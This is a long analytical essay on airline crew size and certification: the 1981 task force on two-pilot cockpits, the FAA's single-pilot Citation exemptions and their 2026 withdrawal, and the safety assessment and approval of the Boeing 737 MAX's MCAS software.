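In 1980, two-crew aircraft made up about 24 per cent of the US scheduled fleet and flew 42 per cent of passenger departures. Scheduled passenger airlines had no fatal accidents that year in more than four million flights. These figures show that a cockpit of two was already normal, but a year without fatal accidents cannot show which size of crew was safer. They also imply that a two-crew aircraft made about 2.3 times as many departures as a three-crew one, because it flew shorter routes. That makes accident rates awkward to compare, as the task force's figures for US passenger jets from 1971 to 1980 show:

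| Accidents | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All, per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related, per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

"Crew-related" means accident investigators listed a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor. Two-person crews did better on three of the four measures and worse on the fourth. Dividing one set of rates by the other gives an average flight of about 55 minutes for two-person crews and nearly two hours for three-person crews. The task force preferred rates per departure because most accidents happen near airports.

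Only the first difference in the table was statistically significant, and most of it came from turbulence injuries to passengers and crew on the three-crew Boeing 747. The task force also compared 737s flown by two-person and three-person crews, which was the comparison closest to a controlled experiment, and found no significant difference.

The rates imply that about 23 of the 74 crew-related accidents involved two-person crews and 51 involved three-person crews. With so few accidents, the true rate per departure for two-person crews could have been anywhere from about half to about 1.4 times the rate for three-person crews. McLucas and colleagues called the two records "statistically indistinguishable" and then concluded that aircraft with two-person crews were "at least as safe". The data support the first statement, but they could not rule out a moderate disadvantage for two-person crews.

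The comparison also depended on which accidents were counted. An FAA study had found a significantly lower accident rate for two-person crews after excluding accidents that the crew could not have influenced. When the task force applied the FAA's criteria more consistently, it excluded 50 more accidents, and the rate for two-person crews was then slightly, but not significantly, higher than for three-person crews.

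Some evidence favoured the unions. In NASA's voluntary reporting system, two-person crews reported significantly more departures from their assigned altitude. Of the near-collisions that three-person crews reported seeing in time to avoid, the third member had spotted the other aircraft first in 37 per cent. The task force gave these reports little weight because nobody had verified them and it often had to guess the crew size. It also pointed to a study of approach and landing accidents, in which the third crew member had warned the pilot of a deviation in only 2 of 12 cases. That study is also poor evidence against a third person, because it left out flights on which a warning had prevented an accident.

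### What the task force criticised and what the FAA changed

The task force approved the outcome but found gaps in the method. The FAA's flight-test guide had a heading for the minimum-crew rule but no chapter under it, so evaluators relied on past practice and Appendix D. The task force wanted written guidance on how weather and air traffic control affect workload. It recommended better rating methods, airline pilots on the certification teams, and tests with several pieces of equipment out of order at once. The FAA also needed more staff who understood software.

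The FAA told the task force that it would publish the certification basis for each new design for outside comment, starting with the 757 and 767. It did not include most of the advice on workload testing in formal guidance until its 1993 circular on minimum crew, long after it had approved both Boeings for two pilots. For the twelve years before the circular, the agency had a rule and a working practice but no complete written guidance on how to apply them.

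ALPA's leaders accepted the verdict, which removed the main obstacle to two-pilot cockpits at the airlines. Eastern, the first airline to order the 757, had agreed under union pressure to keep a third crew member on it, according to Key.Aero. Boeing had already begun building 767s with three-person cockpits when the FAA approved two pilots, and had to rework the aircraft, according to Hamilton (2026) in the aviation publication Leeham News.

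### What became of the fears

ALPA now treats two pilots as the standard. In *Aviation's Safeguard*, an article in the union's magazine, Freeze (2022) says the union agreed to the smaller crew once tests had proved it safe, and calls the present the safest period in commercial passenger aviation. Freeze also writes that Boeing required three people in the first 737s, but according to the task force's chronology, the FAA certificated the aircraft for two.

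The fear of collisions led the task force to support electronic collision avoidance, and airliners now carry systems that detect other aircraft and tell the pilots to climb or descend. The remaining pilot coped in every airline case of pilot incapacitation in the accident data from the 1980s.

None of this proves that removing the engineer was harmless. Three-crew airliners gradually disappeared, which left no comparison group, and training and equipment improved for everyone in the meantime. But if the change did any harm, it was too small to stop airline flying from becoming much safer.

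ALPA's concern about automation remained relevant for longer. The task force accepted that pilots of the 757 and 767 might make different kinds of errors from pilots of older aircraft, and expected that regulators would eventually need new ways to measure workload. The US adopted a rule on designing for crew error more than thirty years later.

### Does the same argument apply to the second pilot?

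People who want to remove the second pilot can point out that, as with the flight engineer, equipment takes over tasks that once justified a crew member, airlines save money, and unions have jobs to protect as well as safety arguments to make. The engineer's removal also shows that experienced pilots can sincerely give warnings that turn out to be exaggerated.

Regulators had a long service record for two-crew jets, however, and no single-pilot airliner has a comparable one. When the task force met, two-crew jets had flown in US service for more than 14 years and made over 19 million departures. Douglas could compare the DC-9-80 with an earlier two-pilot DC-9, and Boeing could compare the 757 and 767 with the 737.

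The larger difference is that after the engineer left, each pilot could still check the other and take over. O'Donnell argued in the 1970s that a third pilot provided redundancy, as a backup system does. That was a weak argument for keeping a third pilot, but it is a much stronger one for keeping a second. Suppose each pilot has a one-in-a-million chance of becoming incapacitated in any hour, the limit in the 1 per cent rule. If the causes are unrelated, the chance of losing both in the same hour is one in a trillion. A third pilot can reduce that risk further, but it is already far below the one-in-a-billion limit for catastrophic failures. A lone pilot's risk is a thousand times that limit.

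Some causes of incapacitation, such as contaminated food or a loss of cabin pressure, can affect both pilots at once, so the real probability of losing both is higher than one in a trillion. Airlines give the pilots different meals to reduce the risk from food. A third crew member would help little if the cabin lost pressure, because they would be breathing the same air.

ALPA's white paper *Reduced Crew Operations*, part of the union's current campaign against smaller crews, estimates that 99.9994 per cent of malfunctions in which pilots intervene end without an accident. It credits this record to teams of at least two pilots. The figure shows how much airlines depend on their crews, but not how many of those malfunctions one pilot could have handled alone.

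The 1981 findings cannot fill that gap either. The task force found 84 incapacitations on US airline flights between 1962 and 1980. None led to a fatal accident, but each of those flights had at least one other pilot on board.

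## Single-pilot exemptions for Cessna Citation jets, 1984 to 2026

The 1981 task force had no record of airliners flown by one pilot, but some business jets have flown that way since the 1970s. The FAA approved some models in Cessna's Citation 500 series for one pilot and near-identical ones only for two. From 1984 the agency also let some pilots fly the two-pilot models alone under conditional exemptions. It ended the practice in September 2026, citing accidents and widespread breaches of the conditions.

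### Two certificates for almost the same jet

The FAA approved the first Citation, the Model 500, in 1971 as a Part 25 aeroplane with a crew of two. In 1977 it approved the Model 501 under Part 23, for one pilot if the aeroplane carries the equipment listed in its flight manual. The 500 and 501 have the same avionics and engine thrust. In 1978 Cessna offered the larger Citation II in both categories, as the Part 25 Model 550 and the Part 23 Model 551.

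The details below come from two 2022 FAA drafts, both titled *Flight Standardization Board Report*, one on the 501 and 551 and the other on the two-pilot models.

| Model | Approved | Standard | Maximum take-off weight (lb) | Minimum crew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | September 1971 | Part 25 | 10,850 to 11,850 | Two |
| 501 | January 1977 | Part 23 | 11,850 | One with listed equipment, otherwise two |
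| 550 (Citation II) | March 1978 | Part 25 | 13,300 to 14,100 | Two |
| 551 | June 1978 | Part 23 | 12,500 | One with listed equipment, otherwise two |

At the time, Part 23 covered aeroplanes of this kind only up to 12,500 pounds, which is also the 551's weight limit. Later Part 25 models were heavier, up to 16,830 pounds for the Encore+ of 2006.

The Citation 550 and 551 differ so little that an owner can convert one into the other. According to the New Zealand Civil Aviation Authority's *Type Acceptance Report* (2020), a Cessna service bulletin allows the conversion for aircraft numbered 2 to 626. The work mostly involves changing markings and placards. An owner who converts a 550 to a 551 gives up 800 pounds of take-off weight, and one pilot may then fly the jet if it has the required equipment. Because the cockpit hardly changes, weight affects the crew requirement here much as it once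 decided which airliners needed a flight engineer.

All these models share one type rating, the qualification a pilot needs for a particular kind of aircraft. A pilot who passes the test alone in a 501 or 551 gets the full rating. One who passes with a co-pilot, or in any of the Part 25 models, gets a rating marked "Second in Command Required".

The FAA's training requirements suggest that flying alone is a much bigger step than changing models. A pilot moving from a standard 501 to a standard 500 needs only aided instruction, such as a lecture or computer course, and no check. Going from two-pilot to single-pilot flying requires the highest of the FAA's five levels of training and checking, which takes place in an advanced simulator or the aircraft itself.

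### The 1984 exemption and its conditions

Cessna received the first exemption, No. 4050, in 1984. Some commenters on its petition were worried about safety. The FAA replied that no data specifically showed single-pilot Part 23 Citations to be less safe than two-pilot Part 25 Citations. It added that the exemption would give operators more flexibility, reduce their costs and supply data to help the agency decide whether it needed a general rule.

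The safety argument was thin because a lack of data showing harm is weaker than evidence of equal safety. The FAA also compared two different groups of aircraft, although the exemption would put one pilot in a Part 25 jet. Still, the Citation 500 and 501 had such similar cockpits that the comparison was a reasonable starting point, if the agency then collected the data it expected.

The FAA kept renewing the exemption. In *Petitions For Exemption; Summary of Petitions Received; Dispositions of Petitions Issued* (1995), it extended Cessna's exemption for four models, provided that pilots met experience and training requirements. In the same notice, it refused to let Business Air fly an Embraer EMB-110, a twin turboprop, at night or on instruments with one pilot and no autopilot, even without paying passengers.

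The conditions for the Citations did require an autopilot. Sprinkle's *CESSNA 550 Citation II Weight And Balance*, a page on an aircraft-data website, summarises those in a 2015 exemption held by a training provider:

- at least 1,000 hours of flying, including 500 in turbine-powered aeroplanes and 50 at night
- an approved course in single-pilot flying, with a proficiency check within ten days of finishing it
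- an autopilot that can follow an approach to the runway
- a boom microphone, which leaves the pilot's hands free
- private flights only, with no charter work

These conditions mostly reduced workload or set a higher standard for the pilot. None would have saved the aircraft if the pilot became incapacitated. Limiting the exemption to private flights kept paying passengers from being exposed to that risk, but not the pilot's family, guests or people on the ground.

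Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Authority copied the arrangement in an exemption (CASA, 2014). Private pilots could fly the same Citations alone if they had completed Cessna's FAA-approved course, passed a single-pilot instrument check every year, and carried Cessna's proof of training.

### How training providers came to hold the exemptions

Cessna was at first the only holder, but by 1995 the FAA had also granted an exemption to Sierra Industries, which modified Citations, for certain aircraft fitted with its equipment. SIMCOM, a training company, asked for one covering both itself and the operators of four models, according to Aviation Week's *Petitioner*. The FAA eventually granted exemptions to training providers working under three sets of rules: Part 61, for instructors and small schools without a special certificate; Part 141, for FAA-approved flying schools; and Part 142, for training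 centres, which usually have simulators.

A provider that held an exemption trained and checked the pilot, then signed a logbook endorsement that allowed the pilot to fly the two-pilot models alone.

Granting these exemptions to training providers was odd, because a provider does not break any rule by teaching. The pilot needs relief from the two-pilot requirement, and the provider has no role in the pilot's later flights. When an exemption ended, the provider's former students might not hear of it and might keep flying alone illegally. The FAA contrasted this with exemptions for airlines, which remain responsible for their pilots and can stop them using the permission. Australia avoided part of the problem by granting its exemption directly to the pilot and the aircraft's operator.

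The system was still in use shortly before the FAA ended it. FlightSafety International, another training company, asked to replace the logbook endorsement with its own training record, and public comments were due by 6 January 2026 (*Flight Trainers Seek FAA Exemption for Smoother Operations*, PRIA, a website that tracks federal rules). SIMCOM also had a petition open, with comments due by 12 January (*SIMCOM Seeks FAA Waiver for Easier Pilot Training Sessions*, PRIA).

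### The review and the decision to stop

In 2024 the FAA learned that some organisations were offering the training under others' exemptions, and it began a review. It found incomplete records, and it found that some providers had given required flight training in an advanced aviation training device, a ground-based trainer that the exemptions did not allow for this purpose. Some designated pilot examiners, private individuals whom the FAA authorises to test pilots, had carried out improper checks and falsified records. The agency withdrew the authority of those involved in falsification.

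The FAA rescinded or refused to extend the exemptions of 13 of the 14 holders under Part 61, because they had broken the conditions or had not answered its requests for information. It did not say how many holders each reason applied to, so the figure does not mean that 13 providers falsified records. The figure does not cover the Part 142 training centres.

The agency put its notice on public display on 25 September 2026 and published it on 28 September. It announced that it would stop issuing these exemptions to training providers and rescind the remaining ones. Pilots with endorsements immediately had to stop flying the two-pilot models alone. The policy took effect on 29 September, according to *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions* (Ryan, 2026), a report for the aviation news site AVweb. Pilots could still use a recent proficiency check to act as captain with a qualified co-pilot.

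The FAA cited two fatal accidents. In one, on 22 May 2025, a Citation flown by one pilot crashed near San Diego, killing all six people on board and injuring eight on the ground. An examiner employed by a Part 61 exemption holder had given the pilot an improper check six months earlier. The improper check is evidence of a breakdown in the exemption system, but investigators had not determined the cause of the crash when the FAA published its notice, so it is not known whether a proper check would have prevented it.

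On 18 December 2025 a Citation II crashed while returning to Statesville, North Carolina, killing all seven people on board, including the retired racing driver Greg Biffle. Ryan reported that Dennis Dutton was the only person on board qualified to command the aircraft. His son Jack, also a pilot, was not qualified as second in command. The FAA did not state whether Dennis Dutton had a single-pilot endorsement. If he had none, the flight broke the two-pilot rule without relying on any exemption, and the accident is weak evidence about the exemptions' safety. This investigation was also still open.

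### What the accident comparison can show

The FAA also reviewed 18 years of Citation accidents. Among Citations flown by one pilot, Part 25 models had accidents at about twice the rate of Part 23 models. The rate was per aircraft, not per flight hour. The Part 23 group included the 501, the 551, and two newer families, the Citation Mustang and the CitationJet.

The notice compared one group of single-pilot operations with another, so the comparison cannot measure what a second pilot adds. Some press reports described it as a comparison between one pilot and two. A summary accompanying Godlewski's *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization* (2026) gave the single-pilot accident rate as twice that of two-pilot operations. AIN's *Bedford Agrees To Continue Cessna Citation Single-pilot Discussion* (2026) attributed a similar statement to FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford.

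To estimate the effect of flying with one pilot instead of two, the FAA would have to compare Part 25 Citations flown by one pilot with the same models flown by two. An indirect estimate would have to assume that Part 23 jets with one pilot were as safe as Part 25 jets with two, as the FAA's reasoning in 1984 implied. In that case, if single-pilot Part 25 jets had twice the accident rate of single-pilot Part 23 jets, they would also have twice the rate of two-pilot Part 25 jets. But the FAA had only a lack of evidence that single-pilot Part 23 jets and two-pilot Part 25 jets differed in safety, and it was looking at a different period.

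Measuring accidents per aircraft instead of per hour could also change the result a great deal. Suppose each group had 100 aircraft over the 18 years, with 12 accidents in the Part 25 group and 6 in the Part 23 group. The figures in the table are invented.

| Hours flown per aircraft per year | Part 25 accidents per million hours | Part 23 accidents per million hours | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 in both groups | 33 | 17 | 2 |
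| Part 25: 200, Part 23: 100 | 33 | 33 | 1 |
| Part 25: 100, Part 23: 200 | 67 | 17 | 4 |

The FAA's figure doesn't show which group was safer per flight hour. The difference in hourly risk would disappear if the Part 25 jets flew twice as much, and would double if they flew half as much, which is plausible for older aircraft.

The count is also ambiguous because the FAA stated only that it used the "total number of aircraft". If that means the whole Part 25 fleet, it includes jets that always flew with two pilots and could not have had a single-pilot accident, so the FAA's figure understates the single-pilot accident rate. In the example, if only half the Part 25 jets ever flew with one pilot, the rate for those jets would be 24 accidents per 100 aircraft, not 12.

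The number of accidents also matters, and the notice did not give it. If two groups of equal size had equal risk, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 10 to 5 about 30 per cent of the time, but one at least as uneven as 40 to 20 only about 1 per cent of the time.

Even if the doubled rate is real, it has several possible explanations:

- **The cockpit.** A comparison limited to the 500 and 501 would have held the cockpit nearly constant. The FAA pooled the 501 and 551 with the Mustang and CitationJet, whose cockpits are more modern, so better equipment could explain some of the gap. Differences in age and weight could too.
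- **The training.** Pilots flying under exemptions depended on courses and checks that the FAA found to be unreliable. Their accidents may reflect the exemptions as providers ran them, and not how safe a properly trained pilot would have been. Some of the flights may have had no valid exemption at all.
- **The pilots.** People who fly an older jet alone may have less recent practice, or spend less on maintenance, than people who buy a newer one. The FAA published nothing on the pilots' experience.

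The agency could separate these by breaking the accidents down by model, hours flown and the pilot's training record, but it may not have all the data it needs. It made what it called conservative assumptions about crew configuration, which implies that it did not know how many pilots were flying in some of the accidents. The exemption was supposed to produce data for a general rule, but after 42 years the FAA could still offer only a rough comparison.

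The data are weak evidence that flying a Citation alone is dangerous, but the FAA did not have to prove that, because the burden of proof is on those who want an exemption. The case for these exemptions depended on special training and checks. Once the FAA found that many of those were missing or false, it had good reason to stop relying on them, even without the accident figures.

### The industry's reply

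The National Business Aviation Association (NBAA), which represents companies that use private aircraft, and Citation Jet Pilots, a group for Citation owners and pilots, objected to the process and the evidence. Heidi Williams of the NBAA said the association supported the FAA's duty to examine safety concerns but questioned an immediate, complete withdrawal without direct notice to operators. Rob Balzano, head of Citation Jet Pilots, said his group had filed freedom of information requests for the data.

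On 29 September the two groups asked for a pause of at least 90 days (Ryan, 2026, *Pilot Groups Seek 90-Day Pause on Citation Exemptions*). They argued that because the FAA had not released the accident data, nobody outside could check the analysis or tell which operators had followed the rules. They wanted compliant operators to keep flying alone during the pause, while the FAA could still act against anyone who presented a specific problem. They also asked for a joint working group to review the findings and develop alternatives.

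The request for data is reasonable, since accident counts, hours flown and training records would settle much of the argument above. The case for a pause is weaker because it depends on the FAA identifying the compliant pilots, which the falsified records make difficult. Pilots can also keep flying these jets with a qualified co-pilot, although that costs money and may be hard to arrange at short notice.

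### A supplemental type certificate instead

At the NBAA's annual convention in October, Bedford conceded that "maybe we could have done better working with industry" but maintained that the decision rested on years of data, AIN reported. Kristie Greco Johnson of the NBAA suggested combining extra training with a supplemental type certificate, and said that some other countries had used such certificates. Bedford called the idea interesting and said it provided "a little more clarity", but insisted that any alternative must give an equivalent level of safety, according to Ryan (2026), in *Bedford Open to New Citation Single-Pilot Path*.

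A supplemental type certificate would avoid the main legal weakness of the exemptions because it would approve a modified aircraft, not a training provider's students, so the approval would not lapse if the provider lost its exemption. If the certificate reduced the minimum crew to one, neither section 91.9 nor section 91.531 would require a second pilot.

The applicant would have to pass the workload test for a smaller crew. Evaluators could compare the cockpit with those of the Citation 501 and 551, which already fly with one pilot. They would have no such comparison for a one-pilot airliner. The comparison would be closest for the older 500 and 550, and less direct for the heavier Encore+, which has different avionics.

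The older Sierra exemption suggests that new equipment may not be enough to make single-pilot flight legal without one. In 1995 its pilots needed both Sierra's supplemental type certificates and an exemption from the two-pilot rules, so those certificates cannot have lowered the minimum crew. A new certificate would have to do that. It would not prevent false records by itself, because pilots would still need regular proficiency checks, which designated examiners could still give.

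Ryan reported on 22 October that the FAA had announced no change of policy and no timetable for restoring single-pilot flying. On 28 October AIN reported that industry leaders were still discussing the issue with the agency's Flight Standards officials.

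## The Boeing 737 MAX and the approval of its flight-control software

Two airliners of the first Boeing 737 MAX model crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, new flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing and the FAA had largely followed the procedure for approving a new version of an old airliner. That makes the MAX a harder case than the Citation exemptions, where the FAA could blame much of the trouble on training providers that broke the conditions.

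Two inquiries examined the approval of that software. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) came from the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a panel that the FAA convened with NASA and nine other aviation authorities. The panel had about five months and mostly studied procedure. Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure spent 18 months on *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) and received about 600,000 pages of records. Their report also judged people's conduct, in much harsher language than the JATR used.

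### What MCAS did and why Boeing added it

The MAX is the fourth generation of the 737, which the FAA first approved in 1967. Boeing gave it larger, more efficient engines and mounted them differently from those on the previous generation, the 737 NG. As a result, at a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air), the nose tended to pitch up further as the aeroplane approached a stall, the point at which the wing loses much of its lift.

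Part 25 has rules on how an aeroplane must handle in tight turns and near a stall, and the JATR judged that the MAX risked failing them without a system to adjust its handling. Boeing's solution was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a function in the flight-control computer. When a sensor reported a high angle of attack, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a large movable surface at the tail, to push the nose down without any command from the pilots. The purpose was to change how heavy the control column felt to them.

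MCAS originally worked only at high speed. Boeing's engineers did not regard it as new, partly because a military tanker version of the Boeing 767 already had a similar function. During flight tests, Boeing found that the MAX also behaved unacceptably near a stall at low speed, so it extended MCAS to work there. The JATR's chairman, Christopher Hart, wrote that a fairly benign system had become "a much more aggressive system".

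The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS used only one at a time, and no limit on its authority would have contained the effects of a fault. If the sensor gave a false high reading, MCAS would move the stabiliser to push the nose down in normal flight. After the pilots corrected the movement, MCAS could reset and push again. The pilots' control column moves the elevator, a smaller tail surface that the stabiliser can overpower if the stabiliser moves far enough. When the FAA later reviewed the repaired aircraft, the first two safety issues it listed were the reliance on a single sensor and the repeated commands.

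### The two crashes

The day before the first crash, a mechanic in Bali fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to a Lion Air MAX. On the next flight the sensor misread and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot, travelling in the spare cockpit seat, recognised the problem and told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabiliser with two switches. The plane landed safely in Jakarta. The captain logged several warnings but did not record that the crew had used the switches.

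On 29 October 2018 the same aircraft took off with a new crew, as Lion Air flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft hit the sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 a sensor began to misread on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, whose aircraft had no known faults before the flight. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the EU and Canada had done so.

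According to the House committee's summary of the Indonesian investigators' final report and the Ethiopian investigators' interim one, a false angle-of-attack reading triggered MCAS in both accidents. The Indonesian investigators also found failures outside the design. The photographs that the mechanic supplied as proof of the sensor repair showed a different aircraft, and a missing log entry left the next crew without the information they most needed. Better maintenance or record-keeping might well have saved the Lion Air flight, but it is less clear that it would have saved the Ethiopian one. A design in which one bad sensor can bring down an airliner needs more protection than good record-keeping can provide.

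Pilot inexperience does not fully explain the crashes either. Both captains had more than 5,000 hours on 737s, although the Ethiopian first officer had only 207.

MCAS misfired on three flights, and only the one with three pilots in the cockpit landed safely. Unions had argued in 1981 that a third person could help when two became overloaded, and the pilot in the spare seat helped in this way. One flight proves little about crew size in general, but it is an example of how a pilot with no other duties can help.

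### How a single sensor passed the safety assessment

Boeing's safety assessment graded a false MCAS activation as hazardous, one step below catastrophic on the scale of failure conditions. That grade required only that the failure be rare enough, whereas a catastrophic grade would have ruled out relying on one sensor, because no single failure may cause a catastrophe.

The grade depended on how quickly pilots would respond. FAA guidance tells test pilots to wait before correcting a malfunction they are testing, often one second for recognition and three for reaction. The JATR found that manufacturers seemed to treat those four seconds as a prediction of how quickly airline pilots would respond. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, or a little over one degree in four seconds, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome.

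The JATR found no studies that supported the four-second response time. The three-second reaction time within it goes back at least to guidance from 1968, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. Test pilots also know which fault is coming and how to respond. In a NASA study, airline pilots took substantially longer than the guidance assumes, even for events they expected. Some private pilots in FAA studies took minutes.

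According to the House committee, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in a document dated 30 March 2016, a year before the FAA approved the aircraft. It was not required to tell the FAA, and did not. One pilot in one test doesn't show how often airline pilots would be that slow, but it was enough to show that four seconds was not a safe assumption for the response time. The hazard grade should not have been kept without further tests.

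Three other steps in the analysis made the system look safer than it was:

- **The failure rate.** To meet the hazardous limit of one in ten million flight hours, Boeing multiplied the chance that the system would fail by a one-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in a particular part of its flight envelope (its range of speeds and manoeuvres). The system itself could then fail once in 10,000 hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each would have 300 failures a year. The JATR understood the one-in-1,000 figure to be a guide for choosing test flights, not for calculating failure rates. Both accident aircraft were on an ordinary climb after take-off.
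- **Repeated activation.** Boeing considered several false activations no worse than one, because it assumed that the pilots would fully correct each before the next. Suppose instead that MCAS moves the stabiliser 2 degrees each time and the pilots take back only 1.5. One activation leaves an error of half a degree, and six leave an error of 3 degrees.
- **Other warnings.** A false angle-of-attack reading also sets off warnings about stalling, airspeed and altitude. Boeing did not adequately consider that these might distract the crew from the moving stabiliser, and nobody fully assessed the workload with all of them active.

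Boeing also studied only the worst combination of sensor faults, in which one sensor fails and the other misreads. It had already graded that combination as catastrophic, so it did not update the study when it added MCAS, and it never examined the effect of a single faulty sensor. Boeing did not update the system's safety assessment when it extended MCAS to low speed, because it regarded high speed as the critical case.

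The MAX was supposed to have an alert that appeared when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. This might have given the crew one more clue, but the alert did not work on most of the fleet. The House committee found that Boeing kept delivering aircraft after it knew about the fault.

### Why the FAA did not stop it

Boeing applied to the FAA in 2012 to amend the existing 737 certificate. Under the changed-product rule, 14 CFR 21.101, a manufacturer must show that the changed parts, and any parts the change affects, meet current standards. Unaffected parts can keep their earlier approval. A changed part can also meet an older version of a rule if meeting the new one would be impractical or add little to safety. The MAX's certificate lists exceptions to about 40 regulations.

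The JATR concluded that Boeing and the FAA had applied this rule properly but that the rule was inadequate. The angle-of-attack sensors fell outside the review because they were the same as on the 737 NG and MCAS did not affect them, even though they affected MCAS. The panel recommended that reviewers also examine any part that can affect a change. It also found that FAA guidance on when a change is big enough to need a new certificate covered mainly large structural changes and left out software and crew duties.

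Section 25.1302, the rule on designing for crew error, should have been another safeguard. Boeing did not identify MCAS as a function that had to comply with the rule, so nobody designed a human-factors test for MCAS.

#### What Boeing told the FAA and the pilots

According to the House committee, an internal Boeing email from June 2013 recorded a plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing function, the speed trim system, to avoid extra certification work and pilot training. A Boeing employee whose job was to represent the FAA's interests agreed to the plan.

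In early 2016, around the time it extended MCAS to low speed, Boeing removed the description of MCAS from the draft manual for pilots. It had no formal process for checking that specialists in operations and human factors agreed. The FAA board that decides what training pilots need therefore did not fully understand MCAS. The FAA had separately told Boeing that many small differences between the NG and the MAX might together require more training. Boeing replied that the guidance did not require considering cumulative effects, and the FAA accepted this in January 2016.

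Boeing briefed some FAA staff on MCAS, but its written description was spread across several documents, many of them revisions of 737 NG papers. The JATR believed that if the FAA's technical staff had understood the details, they would probably have demanded a separate analysis, which would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator.

#### Checks by Boeing's own staff

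US law lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified private people. Under Organization Designation Authorization, Boeing had a unit of about 1,500 people who could approve parts of a design on the agency's behalf. The FAA office that supervised them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, and assigned two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft programme. The FAA initially kept the review of the MCAS safety documents but later delegated it to Boeing.

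The JATR thought delegation, which most aviation authorities use, could be safe with enough oversight. On the MAX, however, it found signs of undue pressure on Boeing's reviewers, who had to try to settle problems inside the unit before going to the FAA's experts. The House committee reported that in 2016 one of these reviewers raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated activation and faulty sensor data, the two faults that later mattered most. Colleagues did not investigate the concerns properly, and the reviewer did not pass them to the FAA.

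This is the strongest evidence against the arrangement because someone spotted the danger but the FAA never heard about it. More FAA engineers might not have helped if they had received the same scattered documents.

### What has changed since

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It added requirements for safety assessments, human-factors evaluations, and modern crew alerts. Two later MAX models have since gone through certification.

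The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the FAA approved the smallest MAX model, the MAX 7, nearly a decade after Boeing unveiled it. In a statement on 3 August, the FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, human factors and crew alerts. Before approving the aircraft, it required new flight-control software, better alerts and a redesigned engine anti-ice system. The old anti-ice system could overheat the engine inlet and weaken the structure around it.

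Approval of the largest model, the MAX 10, followed on 20 October. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, called it the first commercial aircraft certified under the full requirements of the Act. Boeing had flown nearly 1,000 test flights. Boeing's *737-10 completes final certification flight* (2026) reported that the system safety assessments were only 32 per cent complete in July, when the certification flights ended. Finishing them and satisfying the FAA took about three more months, which suggests that the analysis, rather than the flying, determined the approval date.

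The reforms to delegation are less clear-cut. In 2019 the FAA took away Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates, which confirm that each finished aircraft is fit to fly. It has since restored it, according to Value the Markets' *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight*. These certificates concern production. For design approval, the MAX 7 statement shows that the FAA now does more of the critical work itself, at least on a model that has attracted this much attention.

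The JATR also wanted manufacturers' safety engineers to be independent of their designers, and suggested a safety management system (a formal process for finding and controlling risks) as one way to do this. The FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024) extended the requirement for such systems to holders of production certificates, among others. FAA inspectors at Boeing's factories now assess how well the company's system works.

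#### The 2024 system-safety rule

The JATR urged the FAA to speed up a revision of section 25.1309 that a working group had recommended in 2001. EASA adopted the 2001 changes in October 2003, according to a passage of the FAA's rule reproduced in NIST's listing *FAA Advisory Circular 25.671-1*. The FAA's version took effect on 26 September 2024, almost 21 years after EASA's changes.

The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) applies the same criteria to flight controls, engines and other systems. AIN's *FAA Updates Cert Requirements for Safety Systems* (2024) said the rule would make hidden failures in critical systems less likely on newly certified aeroplanes. Sofema Online's *Consideration Reference Notice of Proposed Change to FAA*, a training firm's summary, explained that the proposal would limit catastrophes caused by a hidden fault plus one more failure. If a hidden fault is present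 on one flight in 1,000, and a second failure that occurs once in a million hours would then be catastrophic, the average rate is one catastrophe in a billion hours, which is acceptable. But any aircraft carrying the hidden fault faces a thousand times that risk.

This change is useful, but it probably would not have prevented the MCAS problem, because the bad sensor reading was not a hidden fault and one failure was enough to trigger the system. EASA already had the newer rule in its own standard when it reviewed the MAX's development before the crashes, and its review did not prevent the problem. The change also does not help if the manufacturer assigns the wrong severity to a failure.

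#### Pilot response times

Under the circular that came with the 2024 rule, designers should verify that the crew will recognise a warning and can reasonably be expected to act correctly in time, which discourages them from assuming that pilots will cope. The JATR had asked for more, namely response times from scientific studies, validated for each failure and allowing for surprise and everything else happening in the cockpit. A manufacturer that replaces a pilot with automation will need such figures even more, because the remaining pilot may have to notice the fault alone.

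### The deadline for modern crew alerts

The 2020 Act would have stopped the FAA from approving any airliner without a modern crew-alerting system after December 2022. Neither the MAX 7 nor the MAX 10 was ready by then. Boeing had won an exception from parts of the current alerting rule for the first MAX models, arguing that a different system might confuse pilots used to the NG.

The JATR did not think the facts supported that argument. Some airlines, such as Air Canada, bought the MAX as their first 737, and the Ethiopian first officer had gone straight onto it as a new pilot. The case for common alerts is stronger within the MAX family, because pilots may fly a MAX 8 one day and a MAX 10 the next. But both crashes showed how badly a crew can need clear warnings, and exempting two more models would put many more aircraft with the old system into service.

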